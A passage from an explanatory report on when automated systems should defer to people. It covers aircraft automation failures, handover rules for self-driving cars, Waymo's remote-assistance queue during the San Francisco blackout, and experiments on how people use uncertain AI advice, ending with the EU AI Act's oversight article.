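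The redesign has one exception to the two-sensor rule. If the electronics detect that a sensor's circuit has failed, MCAS continues with the other sensor alone. A false reading from the remaining sensor could then activate MCAS, but only for a single command. The FAA accepts this because it considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable.

The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. To meet this requirement, Boeing made the two flight-control computers check each other's stabiliser commands. If the commands differ for a total of one second, the software can block the faulty ones without waiting for a pilot. In November 2020, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* replaced the 2018 emergency order, which had relied on pilots to follow the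 revised procedure.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who must watch the system and take over when it fails. Failure tends to happen in the rarest and most difficult situations, so taking over requires more skill than routine operation. But automation removes the routine practice that builds and maintains skill.

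Bainbridge's argument covers thinking as well as manual control. An operator who has been running a plant knows its recent history and can anticipate what it will do next, while someone who has only been watching must first work out what is happening, and may have to act before they know. People are also poor at watching for rare events over long periods. She concluded that the most reliable automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

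Flight 447 fits this description closely. In the 30 days before the accident, the co-pilot at the controls had flown 61 hours but made only two take-offs and one landing. Airbus's training manual described training in recovery from unusual attitudes as unnecessary because of the aircraft's protections, but the aircraft lost those protections when the autopilot disconnected. The BEA notes that pilots rarely come near a stall after their initial training, yet the safety model relied on them to recognise one and know what to do.

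Experiments support part of the argument about lost skill. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their manual control was mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. The co-pilots on Flight 447 also failed to work out what was happening, though the flying pilot's abrupt stick movements show that handling was a problem too.

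### Partial handover, clearer displays and practice

One reply to Bainbridge is to hand less control to the crew at once. When its sensors disagree, the redesigned 737 MAX loses one function and leaves the crew flying much as before. An autopilot that lost its speed readings could hold the last safe pitch and a suitable thrust for a minute while the crew worked out what was wrong. On Flight 447, the instruments that measure pitch did not depend on the blocked probes, so holding the pitch might have prevented the climb, but nobody can be sure. A fixed pitch could also be dangerous in strong turbulence or during a landing.

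Bainbridge warned that automation can hide a failure by compensating for a growing problem until it no longer can. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A system that hands over only some of its tasks therefore needs to show clearly what it has stopped doing and why. Investigators of the Birgenair crash had recommended a specific warning for unreliable airspeed readings, but the crew of Flight 447 had to infer the problem from a list of its effects.

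Training is the third remedy, and the kind of training seems to matter. All three pilots on Flight 447 had practised flying with unreliable speed readings in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season. In that exercise, all three readings were wrong by a similar amount, so no failure messages appeared, and the crew flew at low altitude. Air France pilots told the BEA that the exercise caused little or no surprise. The real failure came at high altitude with many messages, and the crew did not connect it with the procedure they had practised.

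Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested this weakness in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*. In a simulator, they presented 18 airline pilots with emergencies such as a stall, sometimes in the form familiar from training and sometimes unexpectedly. The pilots responded quickly and consistently to the familiar versions, but more slowly and less consistently to the unexpected ones. A good result in a routine test can therefore overstate how well a pilot will cope with a real handover.

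Less predictable practice may help. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues split 20 pilots into two groups and trained one on varied, unpredictable problems. That group did better in a later surprise test. The study was small and took place in a simulator, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts or how many accidents such training would prevent. It still supports changing the exercises, which may do more good than adding hours of manual flight.

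### How far the comparison with AI holds

Both aircraft used conventional control software with rules engineers wrote in advance. Boeing could derive a threshold from a sensor's physical properties, and the FAA could analyse more than 4,000 hours of the company's flight and simulator tests. A language model has no comparable tolerance, so its developer has to use graded answers to set the threshold at which it abstains.

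Sensor disagreement, like disagreement between AI models or between repeated answers, also misses errors that all the sources share. In 1996, Aeroperu Flight 603 crashed into the sea after maintenance workers left tape over its pressure sensors, which caused false altitude and speed displays. The pilots relied on altitudes from an air traffic controller, but those figures came from the aircraft's own faulty system, so they agreed with the false displays.

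The need to act within seconds is specific to systems that control something in motion. A radiologist who receives a doubtful mammogram has time to study it from the beginning. But Bainbridge's concern about practice still applies. If a program handles all the easy mammograms for years, the radiologist will see mostly difficult ones, and a new radiologist may never read enough normal images to learn what they look like.

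## Self-driving cars that ask a human to take over

A self-driving car that can't handle a situation alone can hand over in two ways. In some private cars, the person in the driver's seat must start driving again. A robotaxi, which has no driver, keeps control of the steering and brakes and asks a remote worker for advice. In both cases the trigger is uncertainty or a condition outside the system's limits, not the amount of computing used.

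### UN Regulation 157

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers the approval of cars with automated lane keeping, which steer, accelerate and brake in place of the driver. The original version took effect in January 2021 and applied to highway driving at up to 60 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*). Amendments adopted in 2022 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes. Germany approved the first such system, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, in December 2021.

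The driver may do other things while the system is on, so the regulation has to allow the driver time to refocus on the road. The car first issues a *transition demand*, a warning that the driver must resume driving. It must do this before it reaches a planned limit, such as a motorway exit, and as soon as it detects an unplanned one, such as roadworks it can't handle. It also issues a demand if the system has a fault or if the driver leaves the seat, unfastens the seat belt or stops responding.

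| Time since the demand began | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual warning, with a sound or a vibration, and keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Strengthens the warning and adds a physical signal, such as a vibration, if the car is moving |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins to stop by itself if the driver has not taken over |

According to UNECE, any built-in screen the driver is using for something other than driving switches off when the car asks the driver to take over. The car may slow down during the ten seconds the driver has to respond, but it keeps steering and braking. The autopilot on Air France Flight 447 gave the pilots no such period.

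There are two main exceptions. After a severe failure of the car or its driving system, the car may begin to stop immediately. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

At 130 km/h, a car travels about 361 metres in the ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most that the regulation normally allows for this stop, it needs another nine seconds and 163 metres. The regulation requires the car to be able to stop before a planned limit even if the driver never responds. A car that kept its speed until it braked would therefore have to begin the demand at least 524 metres before the limit. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres would be enough.

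### How quickly and how well drivers take over

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the start of the warning until the driver steers, brakes or switches the system off. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

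Some drivers need far longer than average to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 people in a simulator without time pressure and found that they took between about 2 and 26 seconds to respond. Regulation 157 would have allowed the car to begin stopping before the slowest drivers reacted, although the regulation's stronger second warning might have made them hurry.

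After a handover, drivers take longer to steer steadily than to take hold of the controls. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues switched off the automation in a simulator and found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. At 130 km/h, a car travels at least 1.2 kilometres in that time. A driver who takes the wheel after three seconds is well within the ten-second limit but may not be fully in control for another half a minute.

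A shorter deadline doesn't solve this problem. In *Take over!*, Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds to deal with an obstacle. Those with five seconds acted sooner but generally less well. A car could instead hand over gradually, keeping some steering support on until the driver's steering is steady. Like pilots, drivers may also lose skill if the car does most of the driving, and simulator studies lasting an hour or two can't measure that loss.

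### Remote advice

The robotaxis run by Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, have no driver to hand over to. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its remote workers don't monitor the cars continuously. They answer specific questions that a car sends, and the car's software decides whether to use each answer. This reverses the roles in advisory-only mode, where the machine makes suggestions and the person acts.

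The arrangement lets a small staff support a large fleet. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a US team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car.

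Because the car keeps driving itself, nobody has to take the controls within seconds. But the remote worker can be wrong, and the car may not detect the mistake, because a car that asks for help when it is uncertain is often poorly equipped to judge the answer. For the report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, US Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven companies, all of which claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The report cites a case that casts doubt on this claim. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

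### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but a car may first ask a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked during smaller outages.

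The most detailed account comes from Waymo (2026), in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 p.m. | The first signals fail. Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above normal, and answers take longer |
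| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the parking and recall of its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except in areas still without power |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, so the software could usually handle them. But some cars stopped at intersections while they waited for an answer. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Some robotaxis also blocked others. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the remote system treats each car separately.

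Waymo initially claimed that the number of stops was confidential, but disclosed it in the filing. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car was classed as unable to proceed without outside help. The car drove away by itself after over 96% of these stops, and someone had to retrieve it after the rest.

Some reports overstate the number of cars involved. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, both report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That appears to be the number of stops, which averaged almost two per car. The number of stops is also an imperfect measure of the overload, because some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. Waymo did not say how many began with an unanswered request at a dark signal.

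Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, while CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost contact with the company when the 5G mobile network failed. Both may have contributed. The cause affects the remedy, since hiring more remote workers would not help a car that couldn't reach them.

SFCTA reports that stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. A second queue, on Waymo's hotline for emergency services, made this worse because the people who could have helped clear the road were hard to reach when the cars needed the most help. City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

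Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timeline partly supports him. Signals had been failing for five hours before requests surged, and Waymo kept carrying passengers for almost an hour after the surge began. But the software's requests created the surge, so the cars' design and the fleet's management can't be judged separately.

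### Changes and inquiries in 2026

Waymo made two changes to address the surge. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more information about the dark signals and reduces their requests for confirmation. An internal alert warns staff when such requests suddenly increase, so they can respond sooner. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had also improved staffing for major incidents, but it didn't say how many workers it had added.

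Marking the blackout addresses the cause of the car's uncertainty. A single dark signal could be a camera error or a local fault, but a power cut across the whole district is good evidence that the signal really is dark. The car can then proceed without accepting a higher risk of error. This only helps in this kind of emergency. After an earthquake, for example, cars might also be uncertain about damaged roads, debris and people in the street, and information about the electricity supply would not resolve that.

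All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote workers step in. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity. Waymo publishes the number of workers and cars, but not the number of requests per hour or how long each takes, so nobody outside the company can work out whether 70 people are enough.

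The companies disclosed some response times, but these measure network delay rather than the wait for a person. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Both are tiny compared with a two-minute stop. Markey's office argues that network delays matter in dangerous situations, where advice can be out of date by the time it arrives. In a queue like the one in December, the wait depends far more on how many workers are available than on how far they are from the car.

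A California law gives companies until 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line on which emergency services can reach a person within 30 seconds. One dispatcher waited 53 minutes. The requirement does not cover requests from the cars.

ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that, after these changes, Waymo's cars were involved in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, and Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. In November, California ordered the company to stop driving on the state's freeways. Waymo said the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The blackout changes were designed for dark traffic signals, so neither event is evidence that they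 failed.

### Why a queue can fail suddenly

A hypothetical example shows how quickly remote workers can fall behind. Suppose 20 workers can each handle 30 requests an hour, or 600 in total. On an ordinary day the cars send 300 requests an hour, so the workers are free half the time. If the requests arrive independently, a car has only about a 0.4% chance of having to wait for a free worker, according to Erlang C, a standard formula from queueing theory.

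A power cut then raises the number of requests to 1,200 an hour. The backlog grows by 600 every hour, or 10 every minute, while the workers answer 10 a minute. If t is the number of minutes since the surge began, a new request has to wait about

10t / 10 = t minutes.

After two minutes, a car has to wait two minutes for a worker, long enough to meet the time limit in California's definition of a stoppage. After an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes an hour to reach a worker. Even if requests then drop back to 300 an hour, the workers need another two hours to clear the backlog.

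The real pattern would be less regular. A waiting car doesn't reach the next dark signal, so new requests would fall as more cars stopped, but stopped cars can also block others, which may then need help. A request may also take longer than the two minutes assumed in the example if the worker needs more time to understand a confusing scene.

Months of ordinary service would not reveal the weakness of planning for the average number of requests. Cars usually ask for help for unrelated reasons, such as an odd roadwork sign in one district or a faulty sensor in another, so their requests rarely coincide and there is almost no waiting. But a power cut makes hundreds of cars uncertain at the same time, and nearly all of them have to wait.

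Fleet growth has a similar effect. If a company doubles its fleet and each car asks for help just as often, the number of requests doubles. A cautious threshold that suited a few hundred cars can therefore overload the same staff with thousands. After the power cut, Waymo said it was adjusting its confirmation checks to its current scale.

### Capacity and a safe fallback

An operator should therefore decide the threshold for asking a person and the number of people available to answer together. In the example, 40 workers could handle 1,200 requests an hour, but on an ordinary day they would be idle three-quarters of the time. The operator could instead halve the requests during a power cut, as Waymo's blackout marking is meant to do, or take cars off the road before the queue builds.

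Raising the threshold as the queue grows would also reduce requests, and it follows from the earlier point that a backlog increases the downside of each referral. But this policy is dangerous if a car that doesn't ask for help instead drives into an intersection with more uncertainty than usual. A collision is worse than a delayed customer query, so a car that is too uncertain to continue needs a third option besides waiting and going ahead.

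Missy Cummings, who directs an autonomy and robotics centre at George Mason University, wants federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026). Backup staff who could start quickly would help with a surge in requests, but not if the mobile network failed, and no company can employ enough people for every possible disaster.

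The car therefore needs a time limit, after which it does something safe without an answer. Under Regulation 157, a car begins to stop if the driver doesn't respond to its request to take over. Aurora's driverless trucks are designed to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if they need remote advice and no remote worker responds, for whatever reason (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

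Several companies told Markey's office that their vehicles are often designed to pull over if they can't communicate with a remote worker in time. Yet some of Waymo's cars stayed at intersections during the power cut, possibly because they were still connected and kept waiting for workers who were busy. A fallback should treat a lost connection and an unanswered request the same way, because the car has no advice to act on in either case.

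Where the car stops matters as much as when it stops. A car that stops in a traffic lane may keep its passenger safe but delay an ambulance, so a robotaxi should look for a place to pull over before it enters the intersection. The fallback also has to work when hundreds of cars need kerb space in the same few streets at once. Waymo eventually told its fleet to park out of the way and brought the cars back to its depots in waves. Cars that began to pull over after waiting two minutes for an answer would not have had to wait for that instruction.

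## Withholding an answer or offering it as advice: experiments with people

A system that hands a doubtful case to a person can send the case alone, add a notice that it was unsure, or add its best guess. The simulations of medical referral reused decisions that doctors had made without any AI, so they couldn't show whether this choice affects what people decide. Experiments with people can, but the ones described here only test handovers caused by uncertainty, not those caused by reaching a compute limit.

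### Automation bias and the opposite error

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* reports that drivers have followed satellite navigation into rivers, and that students in a simulated emergency followed robots away from the fire exits. In an experiment at Volvo, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. In hospitals, the risk seems greatest when the system's advice sounds certain. The Korea Times (2026) reports that intensive-care doctors tend to defer to such advice even when they instinctively disagree.

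People also make the opposite error and ignore good advice. Some stop trusting a program after seeing it make a mistake, and others rate their own judgement too highly. This makes it hard to predict what a warning will do. If a warning makes people more sceptical of the machine, they will reject more of its suggestions, both wrong and right.

### The Serengeti experiment

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) compared the possible messages using photographs from the Serengeti. Motion-triggered cameras there take far more pictures than conservation staff can check, and about seven in ten contain no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. An AI scores how likely each picture is to show an animal and, like the German screening program, hands over those with mid-range scores.

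The researchers set that range so that the system handed over about 1% of pictures. On past data, the AI was right on 97.8% of the pictures it kept and 57.7% of those it handed over. They estimate that checking the handed-over pictures would take people at most three hours a month, compared with about 302 hours for all the pictures.

The researchers recruited 198 people online and gave each of them 80 pictures that the AI had handed over, chosen so that the AI's prediction was right for exactly half. Participants rated each picture on a scale from "definitely no animal" to "definitely animal". They saw 20 pictures with each of four messages, and nobody told them that the AI had handed over all 80.

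| Message shown with the picture | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| The AI deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

The last two figures are calculated from averages that Bondi and colleagues report for pairs of messages. Overall, telling people that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.0 percentage points, and showing them its prediction lowered their accuracy by 2.4 points. Neither effect is likely to be due to chance. People who knew that the AI had deferred therefore did better when they did not see its prediction.

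Showing the prediction did harm because wrong predictions changed more answers than right ones. Compared with no message, the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on pictures the AI had judged correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on the others. People and the AI tended to find the same pictures difficult. Without any message, participants already agreed with the AI on 69.6% of the pictures it got right, so a correct prediction could change few answers. They agreed with it on only 44.9% of the pictures it got wrong, so a wrong prediction could mislead many more of them. Participants were also more easily swayed when they were unsure of their own answer.

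These figures suggest how accurate the AI would have to be for its prediction to help. If it is right on a share s of the cases it hands over, showing the prediction raises accuracy when

5.1 × s > 8.7 × (1 − s), or equivalently s > 63%.

In ordinary use the AI was right on 57.7% of such pictures, compared with 50% in the experiment. At the 57.7% rate, its predictions would still lower accuracy, but by less than one point, assuming people reacted to each prediction as they did in the experiment.

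Bondi and colleagues think that the notice made people concentrate harder, though they did not record how long participants looked at the pictures. The notice may work less well in practice, because a worker who receives only deferred cases would see it every time and might stop paying attention to it. In the experiment, it singled out some of the pictures. The researchers don't expect the same pattern with other data or with experts. Two specialists who took the survey also did better with the notice, but the four messages affected each of them differently.

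### Radiologists and an AI's probabilities

Professionals might use uncertain advice better than volunteers recruited online, especially if the advice comes with a probability. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; results first released in 2023) tested this with 227 radiologists. The radiologists judged chest X-rays of past patients from a pool of 324. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's probability for each disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

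Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once. However, 33 judged every patient under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the AI's earlier advice. Another 35 read each X-ray first without the AI and then with it. Because few of these diseases have a definitive test, the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

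Working alone, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its probabilities moved their estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's but did not improve their diagnoses on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought their estimates 4.0% closer to the specialists' verdict.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI's advice improved diagnoses when it was confident that a disease was absent, but made them worse when the probability it gave was in the middle of the range. An abstaining system would withhold its answer in those uncertain cases.

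Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. They describe how a radiologist combines evidence in terms of *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

final log-odds = d × own log-odds + b × evidence from the AI.

A person who combines the evidence correctly has d = b = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to what they already know. In the model that best fitted the radiologists' judgments, d was 0.88 and b was 0.26. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read.

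To see how the second mistake does harm, suppose that 10% of patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 15% chance of disease, and the AI gives 40% because of the same shadow. If the AI has detected nothing that the radiologist missed, the radiologist's estimate should stay at 15%. With the weights above, it rises to about 26% because the radiologist has counted the shadow twice.

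Giving the AI too little weight could not have caused this harm by itself, because a doctor who underuses good evidence still adjusts their judgment in the right direction, just not far enough. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could backfire if they kept counting the shared evidence twice.

The researchers then calculated who should decide each case: the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per case and used the AI's probability to assign cases. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, mostly without seeing the prediction. The arrangement with the fewest costly errors would also save about $4.90 of radiologists' time per case, compared with having them read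 every X-ray alone.

This is a good argument for abstention over advisory-only mode, and it leads to the same division of work as the German screening system. But no radiologist in the experiment worked that way. Like the German simulation, the calculation uses readings from a mix of easy and hard cases, and the Serengeti participants seem to have judged pictures differently once they knew the AI had deferred. The experiment also did not test whether feedback or longer experience would teach doctors to use the advice. If doctors combined the advice correctly with their own reading, showing it would be the better choice in many more cases.

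### Choosing what to disclose

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) then tested such divisions of work on people, this time with advice from a language model. In the first stage, 1,501 participants judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned more for correct answers. With each statement they saw a probability that it was true, which came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and which the researchers had calibrated using statements with known answers.

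People's accuracy depended strongly on the AI's displayed probability that a statement was true. When the AI displayed 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment improved accuracy. When it displayed less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better by following the AI. They also took about 40% less time when the AI rated a statement as certainly true than when it displayed 50%.

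In the second stage, new participants worked under five arrangements. The AI alone would have been right on 73.3% of statements.

| Who decides, and what people see | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, with no estimate for individual statements | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
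| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without individual estimates | 74.7% |
| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its exact probability | 74.9% |

The last two rows compare abstention with uncertain advice most directly. Showing the exact probability added 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Participants still had some information when the probability was withheld, because the researchers told them that 57% of the statements they received were true. This was about as informative as a notice that the AI had no firm view.

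Advice was much more useful when people had to decide every case themselves, as a law or an employer might require. It raised their accuracy by more than three points, and showing probabilities in three levels worked as well as giving exact figures. But people with advice still did slightly worse than the AI alone. In another fact-checking experiment, *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 participants with an AI's help averaged 66% accuracy, while the AI alone was right 70% of the time.

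The fact-checkers' main problem was overconfidence in their own judgment. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that participants gave roughly the right weight to the AI's information but too much to their own. A clearer description of the AI's uncertainty would not correct this overconfidence.

The choice between withholding an answer and offering it as advice may also matter in fewer cases as models improve. The researchers repeated their calculation, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best arrangement still gave people a substantial share of the statements, though a much smaller one than before, and was barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The researchers did not test the new model with participants, so the result assumes that people would respond to a given probability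 as they had in 2024.

### Advice based on the same evidence

An uncertain suggestion did harm in the first two experiments but made almost no difference in the third. One likely reason is that the person and the AI shared less information in the third. The volunteers and the radiologists looked at the same images as the AI, but the fact-checkers could search the web while GPT-4o could not. The fact-checkers' unaided judgements were only weakly correlated with GPT-4o's estimates.

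*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the effects of the overlap mathematically, defining it as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The model assumes that people mistake this shared information for new evidence. When the overlap is low, advice helps them despite the mistake. At an intermediate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes their decisions worse, so withholding it is better, but advice from a sufficiently capable AI still helps. The three experiments fit this model, but none varied the overlap, and they also differed in the task, the people and the AI.

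This gives developers a reason to withhold a doubtful suggestion from someone who will examine the same image, and to consider showing it if the system has used records the person has not seen. A notice that the system was unsure carries less risk because it doesn't push the person towards a particular answer. Evidence about dividing cases between people and machines is still limited. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, which summarizes a review of more than 100 experiments, reports that only three split the work this way.

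### The "humble AI" framework

In March 2026, an international group led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed that a medical AI system should ask for the information it lacks when it is unsure. MIT News' *How to create "humble" AI* describes the group's framework, BODHI, as a set of modules that developers can add to existing systems. The first module estimates how certain the system is, taking into account the complexity of the case. If the system's confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, it flags the mismatch and requests a particular test or part of the patient's history, or recommends consulting a specialist.

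The aim is to spare doctors from having to detect false confidence themselves. Lange, one of the framework's authors, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that disagreeing with a fluent, reasonable-sounding system takes considerable mental effort during a busy shift.

The radiology experiment gives this idea some indirect support, since clinical history improved diagnoses on average while the AI's probabilities did not. A new test result also gives the doctor evidence they have not already counted. But the history in that experiment was already on file, whereas ordering another test takes time and money and may delay treatment.

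The researchers have tested the framework on AI models but have not yet reported a test of how it affects clinicians' decisions. MIT News described its introduction to clinicians at the Beth Israel Lahey Health hospitals as still under way. According to The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more 'humble' AI*, two models behaved consistently over repeated runs on a standard benchmark, but their scores for communication quality fell by about 12 percentage points. The researchers argue that the benchmark may reward confident-sounding answers. They may be right, but doctors could also find cautious answers harder to use, and only an experiment with doctors can show whether they do. The framework also depends on a system judging its own certainty well, and the small language models in Theron's tests did this poorly.

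### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law approaches the problem through the person in charge. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. A provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

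- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities.

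These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

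The experiments suggest that awareness of automation bias will not be enough. Before the radiologists began, the researchers explained how the AI worked and how accurate it was, showed them 50 examples and checked their understanding. The radiologists still combined its advice badly with their own judgement. Article 14 also mentions only excessive reliance on a machine. Letting doctors override the AI protects patients from wrong advice, but it also lets doctors reject correct advice.

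That power can also shift blame onto the person who holds it. The Straits Times notes that the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the responsibility when the whole system fails. A hospital would be using its doctors this way if it showed them many doubtful suggestions and then blamed them for accepting a wrong one.

Article 14 doesn't set a numerical threshold of uncertainty above which a system must abstain, or require it to hide doubtful suggestions. A system that displayed its least certain suggestions could meet the requirements if its users understood its limits and could overrule and stop it. Article 14 also doesn't require a person to decide every case, so it seems to allow dividing cases between the AI and doctors, provided that somebody can monitor and reverse the AI's decisions. The provider has to choose the trigger,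 the threshold and the response.
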